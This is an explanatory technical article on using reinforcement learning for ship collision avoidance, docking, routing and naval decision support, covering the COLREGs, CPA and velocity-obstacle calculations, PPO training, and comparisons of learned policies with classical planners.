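# Reinforcement learning for decisions at sea: where it saves time, how it fails and how it is tested before deployment

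## Ship encounters, traffic rules and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A computer program acts, usually in a simulator, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to raise later scores. Researchers have applied it to decisions that ships' crews now make: avoiding collisions, manoeuvring in harbour, choosing a route, and supporting commanders in naval operations. *Towards LLM Enhanced Decision* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which surveys the collision-avoidance work, dates the first attempts to about 2014, with single ships and fixed obstacles. Moving traffic and deep neural networks followed from 2018, and groups of ships learning together from 2021.

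A learned controller takes over part of a job that people do under old, rather loosely worded rules, so this section describes the job and the rules first.

### What the officer of the watch does

On a merchant ship under way, one officer at a time has charge of the navigational watch. *Watchkeeping standards*, from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), reproduces the international text on this duty from the STCW Code (Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping), which begins by requiring the officer to be duly qualified. The officer has to detect other ships, judge whether a collision is possible, decide what each ship must do, and give the helm or engine order. The officer must then keep watching until the other ship is safely past, because it may also turn.

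A navigator can check for collision risk with only a compass. If an approaching ship stays on the same bearing while the distance shrinks, the two ships are on course to collide. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping (Training, Certification and Safe Manning) Regulations, 2021* (published on acts.co.za) require "frequent and accurate compass bearings of approaching ships". They also state that risk may exist even when the bearing changes appreciably, particularly near a very large ship. The bearing of that ship's bridge can change while its bow, a few hundred metres away, could still hit the navigator's own ship.

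Radar measures the range and bearing of objects that reflect its pulses, and a plotting computer derives another ship's course and speed from successive echoes. This estimate lags when the other ship turns. Ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS data can be used without further calculation, but only if the other ship carries the equipment, keeps it on and supplies it with correct data. Charts show depths, coastlines and fairways, and therefore where a ship has enough water to turn. An automatic system uses the same sources and often adds cameras to replace the officer's visual lookout.

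### The rules for two power-driven ships

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs) are the traffic rules of the open sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, summarises them in *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*. The rules distinguish three kinds of encounter between two ships that are under engine power and in sight of each other.

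- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A ship that comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side, must keep clear until it is past. It may pass on either side.
- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two ships on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses" both turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** The ship that has the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead of the other.

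When two ships cross or one overtakes the other, the give-way vessel must manoeuvre and the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed, which makes its movements predictable to the other ship. A head-on meeting has no stand-on vessel.

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". Under Rule 8, avoiding action should come "in ample time", and a change of course or speed should be large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other ship, by eye or on radar. A series of small alterations should be avoided. An automated system that changed course by two degrees every minute could keep a safe distance and still leave the other ship's officer unable to tell whether anyone had noticed his ship.

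The stand-on vessel's duty under Rule 17 changes as the ships approach each other. At first it must keep its course and speed. Once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, the stand-on vessel may act to avoid collision "by her manoeuvre alone". When the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision by itself, the stand-on vessel must act. The rule specifies no distance or time for either change.

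The 22.5 degrees is almost the only number in these duties, so engineers who turn the rules into formulas have to supply the rest themselves. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* (2026), a preprint covering 121 references, lists ambiguous rule formalisation among the field's persistent barriers. The duties also apply only between ships in sight of one another. In fog, when a ship detects another by radar alone, Rule 19 applies instead and neither ship is the stand-on vessel. Finally, the duties are defined for pairs of ships. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues point out that a ship in heavier traffic may have to hold a steady course for one neighbour and turn for another, which forces it to break one rule or the other. They restrict their own study to two vessels for this reason.

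### One encounter in numbers

Suppose that own ship, the vessel under control, heads north at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour). A target ship, a vessel that own ship must take into account, is 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of own ship and heads west at 10 knots. Each ship is 4 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, so both reach it after 24 minutes.

Navigators describe such a meeting with two quantities. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the point at which the ships come nearest if neither changes course or speed, and its usual measure is the distance between them there, which many papers write as DCPA. The time until then is TCPA. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the target's position relative to own ship and $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity relative to own ship. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (2026) gives the standard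 expressions:

$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}, \qquad \text{CPA}^2 = \|\mathbf{p}\|^2 - \frac{(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v})^2}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{p} = (4, 4)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (-10, 0) - (0, 10) = (-10, -10)$, with east first and north second. The dot product is −80 and the squared relative speed is 200, so TCPA is 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, and CPA² is 32 − 32 = 0. The target is crossing from own ship's starboard bow, so own ship gives way.

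If the target starts one mile further north, CPA becomes about 0.7 miles and TCPA 27 minutes, and the target crosses a mile ahead of own ship. The two cases look much alike by compass at first. The target's bearing stays at 045 degrees in the first case and goes from 039 to 037 degrees in the first six minutes of the second. The rules leave to judgement whether a pass at 0.7 miles counts as a risk of collision, and the answer would differ between a busy strait and an empty ocean.

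The same arithmetic shows why the rules require early and substantial action. The last three rows below start from the original collision course and assume that own ship turns instantly, so their results are better than any real ship could achieve.

| Case | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes from the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Target 4 miles east, 4 north; nobody acts | 0 | 24 |
| Target 4 miles east, 5 north; nobody acts | 0.7 | 27 |
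| Own ship turns 10° to starboard at once | 0.5 | 22 |
| Own ship turns 30° to starboard at once | 1.5 | 19 |
| Own ship turns 30° to starboard after 12 minutes | 0.7 | 21 |

Waiting until half the time has gone halves the clearance that the same turn buys.

Both quantities assume that neither ship changes course or speed, and they are sensitive to their inputs. If the target in the first case is actually making 9 knots instead of 10, the CPA is 0.3 miles instead of zero. The assumption matters most for warnings given far in advance. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a warning for a pair of ships with a CPA of 226 metres and a TCPA of 101.6 minutes. A ship at 10 knots covers about 17 miles in that time, and the 226-metre CPA holds only if neither ship alters course.

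### From one manoeuvre to all of them: the velocity obstacle

CPA assesses one combination of courses and speeds. To compare alternatives for own ship, a planner needs the velocity obstacle, which is the set of own-ship velocities that would lead to a collision if the target keeps its course and speed. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) treats both ships as discs, then shrinks own ship to a point and enlarges the target by own ship's radius. The two lines from the point that just touch the enlarged disc form a cone, and any relative velocity inside it leads to a collision. Adding the target's velocity to every velocity in the cone gives the own-ship velocities to avoid.

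Suppose the ships in the example should stay at least half a mile apart. The target is 5.7 miles away, so the cone extends about 5 degrees to either side of the 045-degree line. Own ship's velocity relative to the target points along 045 degrees, the centre of the cone. A 10-degree turn to starboard shifts that direction to 050, which is barely inside the cone, and a 30-degree turn shifts it to 060, which is well outside. Own ship could also leave the cone by keeping its heading and slowing below about 8.4 knots.

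The ship could also speed up to 12 knots and cross ahead of the target with half a mile to spare. That velocity is also outside the velocity obstacle, but under Rule 15 the give-way vessel should avoid crossing ahead. The geometry doesn't include traffic rules, so a planner has to add them.

### Planners that calculate the manoeuvre

Patil and colleagues build the COLREGs into a velocity-obstacle planner. For each ship whose CPA and TCPA fall below set thresholds, the planner replaces the velocity obstacle with a single straight boundary, on the right or left of the cone as the COLREGs require. It then picks the permitted velocity closest to own ship's preferred velocity, or commands a stop if no velocity qualifies. They tested the method in simulated encounters. Much of the appeal of such methods is that an engineer can see which constraint forced a given turn.

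Wu and colleagues call velocity-obstacle methods computationally inefficient and unable to model how a ship really responds. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with Patil and colleagues' planner, which solves for two numbers under a few linear constraints. The second is more convincing, because that planner represents the ship's inertia only as a cap on how much the velocity may change per time step, while a loaded ship takes a while to start turning and longer to stop.

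Model predictive control deals with this directly. At each step, the controller uses a mathematical model of the ship to search for the sequence of rudder and engine commands with the best predicted result over the next several minutes, subject to limits on clearance and control effort. It carries out the first command, measures the ship's new position, and solves the problem again. Patil and colleagues note that the computation required can grow significantly with denser traffic and longer prediction horizons. Wu and colleagues consider dependence on the model the method's weak point when gusts or currents change suddenly.

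For whole voyages, planners more often use search algorithms such as A*, which look for the path through charted water that minimizes a measure such as distance or time. One of the methods above then handles encounters with other ships.

### Learning from reward

With reinforcement learning, most of the calculation happens before use. Müller and colleagues' simulated vessel is a convenient example because its task is simple. It must reach a goal and deal with one other ship on the way.

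The *state* is everything that determines what happens next, including how the other ship is about to steer. The controller receives only an *observation*, here eleven numbers: own ship's speed and rate of turn; the target's distance, direction, speed and relative heading; and the distance and direction of the goal. Each angle takes two numbers, a sine and a cosine. Water depth, wind and visibility are missing, so this controller could not distinguish an encounter in clear weather from one in fog, where different rules apply. The *action* consists of a forward acceleration and a turning acceleration. The simulator then advances by one time step and returns a *reward*. In this study the reward rises with progress towards the goal and on arrival. It falls with heavy use of the controls, pointing away from the goal, unusual speeds, breaking a traffic rule and coming too close to the other ship.

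The *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts it to maximise the sum of rewards over time, normally with later rewards *discounted*, so that a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below one. The choice of $\gamma$ needs care at sea because dangerous situations develop slowly. If a policy acts every ten seconds, the collision in the worked example is 144 steps ahead. At the start, the collision penalty counts for about 24% of its full value with $\gamma = 0.99$, but less than 0.1% with $\gamma = 0.95$, which is too small to give the policy much incentive to turn early.

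The policy in current work is usually a deep neural network, a chain of simple calculations with many thousands of adjustable weights. Müller and colleagues use two layers of 128 units followed by a layer with memory. Memory is useful here because the eleven numbers do not include the target's rate of turn, so the network can detect a turn only by comparing successive observations.

Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage that reinforcement learning needs no explicit model of the environment. The learning algorithm does not use the equations of motion, but a project that trains in a simulator still depends on a model, because the simulator is one. The simulator in Müller and colleagues' study moves each ship in the direction it points, with no sideways drift, so a policy trained there never encounters drift during training.

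### Proximal policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the training method that appears most often below. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular algorithms of its kind. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator, often in many copies at once, and record observations, actions and rewards. The policy chooses with some randomness, so it tries different things.
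2. For each action, estimate its *advantage*: how much better or worse things turned out than a second network, which predicts future reward, had expected.
3. Adjust the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. Go over the same batch several times, then discard it and start again.

The danger lies in the third step. A batch of experience is a small and noisy sample, and if the algorithm squeezes too much out of it the policy can lurch into behaviour that the data never supported. PPO limits this with a clipped objective:

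$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at time $t$, $\rho_t$ is the probability of that action under the new weights $\theta$ divided by its probability under the old ones, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ denotes an average over the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, suppose the old policy turned to starboard 10% of the time in some situation and the turn worked out well. Raising that probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so the full penalty still applies if an update has made a bad action more likely.

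Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the training objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit on policy changes, it was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because of a very bad result on one task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as removing the incentive for large policy changes, which is weaker than forbidding them. The clip also applies only to how much the policy changes between training rounds and doesn't restrict what the ship does.

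### Learning from examples, and meeting something new

Ships already use deep learning in camera systems that detect other vessels. These systems are normally trained by supervised learning, in which people label thousands of images and the network learns to reproduce the labels. The network's output for one image has no effect on the next. Reinforcement learning is harder because nobody labels the correct rudder angle, a poor decision may have no bad effect until twenty minutes later, and each action changes what the policy observes next. The two are often used in series, with the detector supplying part of the policy's observation, so the policy also acts on the detector's mistakes.

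Both are vulnerable to distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. Training fits a policy's weights to the situations it includes, so good results in those situations are weak evidence of how the policy will perform in others.

In simulation, Müller and colleagues tested a baseline policy trained on randomly generated encounters. In new encounters of the same kind, it complied in 78.3% of the cases where a give-way rule applied. In encounters found by an automated search for rule violations, it complied in 35.9%, a drop of about 42 points. Some of that drop reflects harder encounters, since policies trained on encounters from the search also did worse on them. Their compliance fell less, however, from about 90% to about 72%, a drop of some 17 points.

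## Which decisions at sea a learned policy could speed up

Before a decision on a ship's bridge takes effect, the crew or the equipment must detect the situation, work out what to do and, where someone has to approve the answer, check it. The ship must then respond to its rudder and engines. A learned policy shortens the time needed to work out what to do. It can also remove the check, but only if the owner and the authorities allow it to act without approval. Whether a policy is worth training for speed therefore depends on how much of the total delay is calculation.

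### Where the speed comes from

Model predictive control searches for a manoeuvre at every step, whereas reinforcement learning searches during training. On board, each decision then takes one pass through the trained network, which is a fixed list of multiplications and additions. The first two layers of the network that Müller and colleagues trained for two-ship encounters need about 18,000 multiplications, which would take 18 microseconds on a processor that does a billion per second.

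Such a network needs little computing power. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) used a learned policy to steer a 36-kilogram catamaran towards floating waste. The policy was small enough to run on the CPU of a Jetson Xavier, a small embedded computer, while the GPU detected objects in the camera images. The team chose not to repeat earlier comparisons with classical controllers.

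Some of the clearest side-by-side timings come from road vehicles. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran a policy and a model predictive controller on the same embedded computer for a one-tenth-scale car, and the policy was 64 times faster. Such ratios depend heavily on how well the slower method is programmed. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) programmed the same electric-vehicle control problem in two ways. The learned policy was about 290 times faster than the first version, which ran through an interpreter and often missed its 100-millisecond deadline. It was only 40 times faster than the compiled version, which never took longer than 31 milliseconds. The paper acknowledges that the compiled version's speed weakens the argument for using learned control to save computing time.

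Planners for ships can be much slower than either. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) presents a simulator for small autonomous vessels and includes a classical planner that tries many candidate trajectories at each step. The planner took more than a second per step, too slow for the usual rate of one decision a second. However, it was written in single-threaded Python, and a graphics processor could evaluate all the candidates at once because they don't depend on one another.

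Docking planners look minutes ahead and take noticeable time to compute a plan. *Trajectory Planning and Control for Automatic Docking of ASVs with Full-Scale Experiments* (Bitar, Martinsen and colleagues, 2020) reports well under a second per plan for a small ferry. The planner in *An Optimization-Based Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020) took up to 7.7 seconds to prepare its first plan and then about half a second for each improvement.

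A learned planner can also be slower than simple rules of thumb. *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning* (2026) trained a policy to plan a path through every cell of a sea area, as a search or survey requires. The rules of thumb were at least 30 times faster, although they solved an easier version of the problem.

The last column of the table below shows how far a ship travels at 10 knots while the classical planner runs.

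| Study | Task and processor | Learned policy | Classical planner | Distance at 10 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Scale-model car; Jetson Orin AGX | 0.2 ms | 13.2 ms | 7 cm |
| *Energy-Aware Path Following* | Electric road vehicle | 0.4 ms | 16.3 ms compiled, 117.6 ms interpreted | 8 cm, 60 cm |
| *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning* | Covering a sea area; policy on a graphics processor | 30.6 ms | under 1 ms to 31 ms | 16 cm at most |
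| Bitar and colleagues | Docking a 5-metre ferry | – | 0.3–0.7 s | 1.5–3.6 m |
| *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* | Planning for a small vessel; Intel Core i7-1260P | – | 1.3 s | 7 m |
| *An Optimization-Based Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* | Docking, first plan | – | 1.5–7.7 s | 8–40 m |

Predictable timing may matter more than the average time saved. A network of this kind performs the same number of operations in any traffic, while a solver can take longer in difficult situations. The planner in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* took more than two seconds when the vessel was near its limits of speed or turning rate, and Bitar and colleagues note that their planner has no formal performance guarantee. An engineer can promise that a policy will produce a decision on time, but needs separate evidence that the decision will be good.

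A learned policy reduces computing on board but needs computing beforehand for training. Training the reinforcement-learning policy in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* took about 42 hours because the simulator ran no faster than real time. In that time, the slow planner could compute about 116,000 steps, enough for 32 hours of sailing at one decision a second. Faster simulators shorten training, but a new hull or a changed reward may require training again.

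Safety measures can also add back some of the computation that a learned policy saves. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), a second program checks the policy's simulated actions by solving an optimisation problem that covers the next 25 seconds, so a ship using this design would still have to run a solver.

### Fifty-eight seconds from a breakwater

At 10 knots a ship covers 5.1 metres a second, so it reaches a breakwater 300 metres ahead in 58 seconds. If $d$ is the distance and $v$ the speed, the spare time is

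$$M = \frac{d}{v} - \left(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{ship}}\right)$$

Suppose a small cargo vessel needs 150 of those metres, or 29 seconds, to turn clear of a fishing boat that comes out from behind the breakwater. The sensors need 10 seconds to detect the boat and estimate its course and speed, and the officer takes another 15 seconds to review and accept the proposed manoeuvre. These invented values add up to 54 seconds, which leaves the planner about 4 seconds.

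The 4 seconds available for planning are enough for a policy that answers in less than a millisecond or a planner that needs 0.7 seconds, but not for a planner that needs 7.7 seconds. Replacing the 0.7-second planner with the policy saves less than 4 metres of travel, whereas removing the officer's check saves 77 metres. Slowing to 6 knots gives the ship 97 seconds in total, and if it still needs 150 metres to turn, the time available for planning rises from 4 seconds to about 24.

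Small boats have similar limits on a shorter timescale. The thrusters on Batista and colleagues' catamaran need a new command at least every tenth of a second. The boat's motor controller restricts how quickly those commands can change, so the thrust lags behind the policy's commands.

### Collision avoidance in open water

Two merchant ships on crossing courses may have 24 minutes before they meet. The officer on watch spends much of that time checking whether the other ship's bearing changes and judging how early and how far to turn. Once the officer gives the order, the ship takes time to turn. A learned policy would recommend the new heading or steer the ship onto it.

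Calculation takes up very little of this time. Even the planner that takes 1.3 seconds could start over about 1,100 times in 24 minutes. *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trains a controller for a simulated supply ship, lists excessive computation time as a drawback of earlier reactive methods, but this matters little when ships are miles apart. The paper also criticizes those methods for needing a precise mathematical model of the vessel. That drawback is more relevant, although a simulator needs such a model too.

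The case for using a learned policy in open water would be stronger if it made better decisions among several ships, where the rules for pairs of ships conflict. The evidence that it does comes mostly from simulations. Wu and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, selected from 346 database records, and the field results they describe for single ships concern fixed obstacles. In one trial on real water, a learning algorithm corrected the heading for wind and current at speeds of up to 20 knots and reduced the average deviation from course by 42.3% compared with traditional methods. No other ship had to give way or stand on during that trial.

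Fast decisions can do harm on a heavy ship. Sarhadi, Naeem and Athanasopoulos (2022), in *A Survey of Recent Machine Learning Solutions for Ship Collision Avoidance*, noticed aggressive rudder movements in a simulated multi-ship study. A policy that reverses the rudder every few seconds wears out the steering gear and doesn't help a ship that needs half a minute to respond. It would also make the ship's movements hard for officers on other ships to predict.

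### Ports and congested water

In a harbour approach, the bridge crew has a minute or two to decide, and sometimes less. They must spot small craft that carry no AIS, talk to the port by radio and keep track of several possible collisions at once. A policy could select a new heading every second as the traffic changes. However, detection is often the slow part, and faster planning doesn't help avoid a boat hidden behind a moored ship until the boat is detected.

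*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned policy with a velocity-obstacle planner in simulation. The ship had to cross one of two maps, each 2 kilometres square, with three fixed and three moving obstacles. On the coastal map the learned policy reached its goal in 93% of runs and the planner in 70%. On the port map the figures were 90% and 67%.

The comparison is weaker evidence for learning than the size of the gap suggests. Cui and colleagues attribute the planner's failures to its ignoring the ship's dynamics and delays in the controls. Model predictive control accounts for dynamics, but they didn't test it. Their own system also uses velocity obstacles, to rule out dangerous headings before the policy chooses. Another policy, which learned about velocity obstacles only through its reward, succeeded in 47% of runs on the port map, worse than the plain planner. The moving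 obstacles followed fixed loops at constant speed and never reacted to own ship. The paper reports ten test runs per map for the planner, which can't produce a rate of 67%, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

When Cui and colleagues moved the policy to a 17-ton vessel, it made one decision a second. Most of the classical planners in the table could have matched that pace, so computing speed was not the bottleneck here either.

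*IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) trained one policy for several vessels to share, starting with easy scenarios and adding harder ones. In simulation it succeeded about 10 to 15% more often than policies trained separately for each vessel or without the gradual increase in difficulty. All the reported comparisons are with other learned policies, so they can help a port choose among reinforcement learning methods but not decide between reinforcement learning and a conventional planner.

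### Docking

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) divides docking into three stages: the approach from open water, the berthing at the quay, and the mooring, when the crew ties up the ship. Wind and current matter more as the ship slows down, and the quay leaves little room for error. The four simulated manoeuvres in *An Optimization-Based Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* lasted between 7 and 14 minutes. The ship's slow motion took up nearly all of that time, and preparing the first plan took at most about 1%.

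The same optimiser spends a few seconds of calculation improving each manoeuvre. This step cut the total force that the thrusters had to apply over a manoeuvre by 41 to 49% and made every manoeuvre slightly shorter. A policy that answered at once but used twice the thrust would be a poor replacement.

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* describes a policy trained with PPO in a simulation of the harbour in Trondheim, Norway. According to *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022), the policy learned to berth from up to 400 metres away. Both papers argue that learning is useful here because traditional controllers need accurate mathematical models of the ship and its surroundings, which are hard to obtain at low speed next to a quay.

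In October 2019, Bitar and colleagues docked a real ferry, the 5-by-2.8-metre *milliAmpere*, in Trondheim without machine learning. A pilot stopped it about 40 metres from the berth and switched on the automatic docking system. An optimiser planned the ferry's next 120 seconds of motion using a map of the harbour and a simplified model of the ferry. A conventional feedback controller then followed the plan, correcting ten times a second for wind and errors in the model. The ferry reached its berth without a collision.

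They replanned only every ten seconds, although a plan took less than one second, because more frequent replanning kept resetting the difference between planned and actual position to zero before the feedback controller could correct it. A faster planner would just have been idle for longer. The feedback controller also compensates for much of what the model leaves out, which answers part of the complaint about models.

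The trial took place in light wind, the planner handled only fixed obstacles, and the ferry had trouble holding its planned heading. It still provides evidence from a real quay, whereas the evidence for the learned policy comes from a simulation.

Learned policies and model predictive control have given similar results on the same small vessels. *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested both on a rounded rectangular path at 0.6 metres a second. On one vessel, a policy that adapts to the hull had an average position error of 4.0 centimetres, against 4.6 for model predictive control, but a larger heading error, 2.5 degrees against 1.9. The control loop ran ten times a second and the satellite receiver supplied only seven positions a second, so even a controller that calculated a hundred times faster would not have had newer positions.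 The best argument for the policy is that it moved to a second vessel without retraining. A shipyard that equips many different hulls might value that more than the 0.6-centimetre improvement in position error.

### Weather routing and traffic management ashore

A ship's master or a routing office chooses an ocean route hours or days ahead and revises it as new forecasts come in, usually every six or twelve hours. Forecast quality and negotiations over the arrival time delay the decision more than the calculation does. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* describes search methods as the natural choice for routes across known waters. Such a method can run for ten minutes without delaying anyone, so for a single ship, speed is no reason to replace it with a learned policy. It also produces a route that the master can inspect and change.

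A learned policy saves more time when an office needs thousands of routes at once. Suppose a company with 200 ships wants a route for each ship in each of 50 weather scenarios, or 10,000 routes in total. A conventional search that takes ten seconds per route needs 28 hours on one processor, while a policy that takes 30 milliseconds per route needs five minutes. But 28 processors would finish the conventional search in an hour, well before the next forecast, and renting them is easier than training and validating a policy.

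Port authorities and traffic services ashore decide which ships may enter, where the others should anchor and how to route them through the approaches. Warnings to ships can be a matter of minutes, but schedules cover hours, and much of the time is spent coordinating pilots, tugs and berths. Before changing a schedule, an authority might want to test it on months of simulated traffic. Each simulated ship has to make its own decisions, and because nobody has to approve them and no real ship has to turn, the speed of the test depends only on computation. Such simulations therefore benefit more than any other use considered here from a policy that needs little computation per decision.

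*JaxNaviSim* (2026) is a simulator intended for such work. It covers anchorages and traffic separation schemes, the charted lanes that keep opposing streams of ships apart. Ships controlled by its learned policies usually reach their destinations but often collide. Refining the policies' actions substantially reduces the collisions. Before estimating the risk of a new anchorage, an authority would have to distinguish the collisions that real traffic would have from those that the policies cause. The main results may also overstate the policies' performance, because the researchers used the test data to choose which saved version of each policy to report. In a further check, they chose the version using data from October and tested it on data from November and December.

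### Naval decision support

In some naval decisions, minutes or seconds matter and there are more possible responses than a person can compare. In published research, researchers have used PPO to train policies that schedule a fleet's defensive measures against simulated attacks, in a simulator built with advice from subject-matter experts. They optimised first for reliable defence and then for using less of the fleet's limited inventory, and measured how much less reliable the defence became as a result. They treat human involvement and safety assurance as unsolved problems. The results come from simulation and don't establish how such a policy would perform in service.

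Barton (2023), in *Modeling Naval Fleet Action Sequences and Adversary's Responses with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a deep Q-network to study fleet movements in a wargame at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The network estimates the future reward of each available action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. In a combat simulation, it outperformed all the other computer agents in the study and, in some scenarios, human players. Its opponent followed fixed rules, which a policy can learn to exploit, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against an adversary who changes plans. Barton proposes using the method to offer suggestions to captains and their staffs.

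*Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (Tate and Cooke, 2024) describes the Intelligent Ship project, in which the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) connected several software agents and human operators in a simulated command system. Agents for navigation, power and defence can recommend incompatible actions, so the project tried an arbitrator based on reinforcement learning to resolve the conflicts. In the last phase, the team reconsidered which technique to use for each type of decision, weighing fixed rules, optimisation and reinforcement learning according to how complex the decision was, how quickly it had to be made and how much explanation it needed.

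The same phase produced a framework for choosing how much to automate each decision, from decision support to full automation, based on the time available, the risk and the complexity. This is more useful to a navy than one level of automation for the whole ship, because some decisions on a watch can allow hours and others only seconds. Military advisers had tested the integrated system in the second phase, in a qualitative evaluation of trust, usability and the operators' situational awareness. Such a test can show whether people would work with the agents, but it can't measure how much time the agents save.

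### What commercial products use

Bitar and colleagues noted in 2020 that Wärtsilä and Rolls-Royce (whose marine business became Kongsberg Maritime) had demonstrated automatic docking but had not made details of their methods public. In 2022, Sarhadi and colleagues judged that commercial ships with machine intelligence that could operate by themselves in all conditions were "still a long way off".

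In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) reports that the IMO adopted a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Kei is a vice president at ABS, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and checks that they meet them. He writes that the industry has turned from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones, and he expects early steps to rely on monitoring and advice to the crew. He also finds no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation systems, so buyers can't easily compare makers' claims.

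None of these accounts describes a commercial product that uses reinforcement learning to choose manoeuvres. A maker may use the method without announcing it, so whether any product on sale in 2025 and 2026 does so remains an open question on this evidence. The word "AI" in a brochure may refer to a camera system that recognises ships, while a conventional planner decides where to steer. A buyer should ask which component selects the manoeuvre, whether it was trained or programmed, and whether its weights can change after approval.

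### When to choose a learned policy

Before choosing a learned policy, a team should run a compiled version of the best available classical planner on the computer that the ship will carry, and record its slowest decisions in heavy traffic. If even those arrive in time, computing speed is no reason to train a policy. If they don't, a coarser search or a better processor may cost less than training one.

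A policy has a better claim in any of these cases:

- The work requires very large numbers of decisions that no person will check one by one, as in simulating a port's traffic.
- The planner's average time is acceptable but its worst case isn't, and the ship can't wait.
- The policy has outperformed a planner that takes the ship's dynamics into account, in the same scenarios and with the same sensor data. Beating other learned policies doesn't count for this purpose.
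- One policy can serve many different hulls that would otherwise each need a separately tuned controller.

A classical planner is better than a learned policy when the officer approves each manoeuvre and has time to do so. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* says advice to a crew should be interpretable, auditable and easy to override. A planner that can show which ship or shoal ruled out a heading comes closer to this than a network that outputs a rudder angle. A classical planner is also better when the vessel, its loading or its harbour changes more often than the team can retrain and retest the policy.

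If the ship must carry an optimiser to check the learned policy, and that optimiser could find a safe and efficient manoeuvre by itself in the time available, the team should let the optimiser steer instead of the policy.

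## Writing the rules of the sea into a reward

To train a policy, a team has to specify the task through the observation, the set of actions and the reward. The policy isn't given the text of the COLREGs, so engineers have to translate each duty into measurements, limits and scores. Training then optimises the policy against this translation, including any mistakes in it.

Müller and colleagues released a preprint of their two-ship study in 2025 and published the journal version in July 2026. They changed both the observation and the reward between the two versions, which makes the study a useful worked example.

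### What the policy observes and does

In the preprint, the policy received nine numbers: own ship's speed, heading and rate of turn; the other ship's distance and direction, and the change in that distance since the last step; the distance and direction of the goal; and the number of steps left in the run. These didn't include the other ship's heading, which largely determines whether a meeting is head-on, crossing or overtaking. A ship that own ship is overtaking and one that is about to cross can have the same direction and closing rate. The network had no memory, so it couldn't work out the heading from earlier observations. At best, such a policy can learn an average response to ships that require different responses.

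The journal version adds the other ship's speed and relative heading, and gives the network a memory. The memory also helps with the give-way rule, because the simulator scores a give-way turn by comparing the ship's heading with its heading when the duty began, and no single observation contains that earlier heading.

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) describes a policy that controls a simulated 175-metre container ship using 27 observations. Four sectors around the ship (ahead, port, starboard and astern) match those in the COLREGs, so the observations include some of the geometry of the rules. For each sector, the policy receives the distance, angle and closing rate of the vessel detected there, out to 8 kilometres. Each sector can represent only one ship, which is enough for a two-ship study but not for a harbour.

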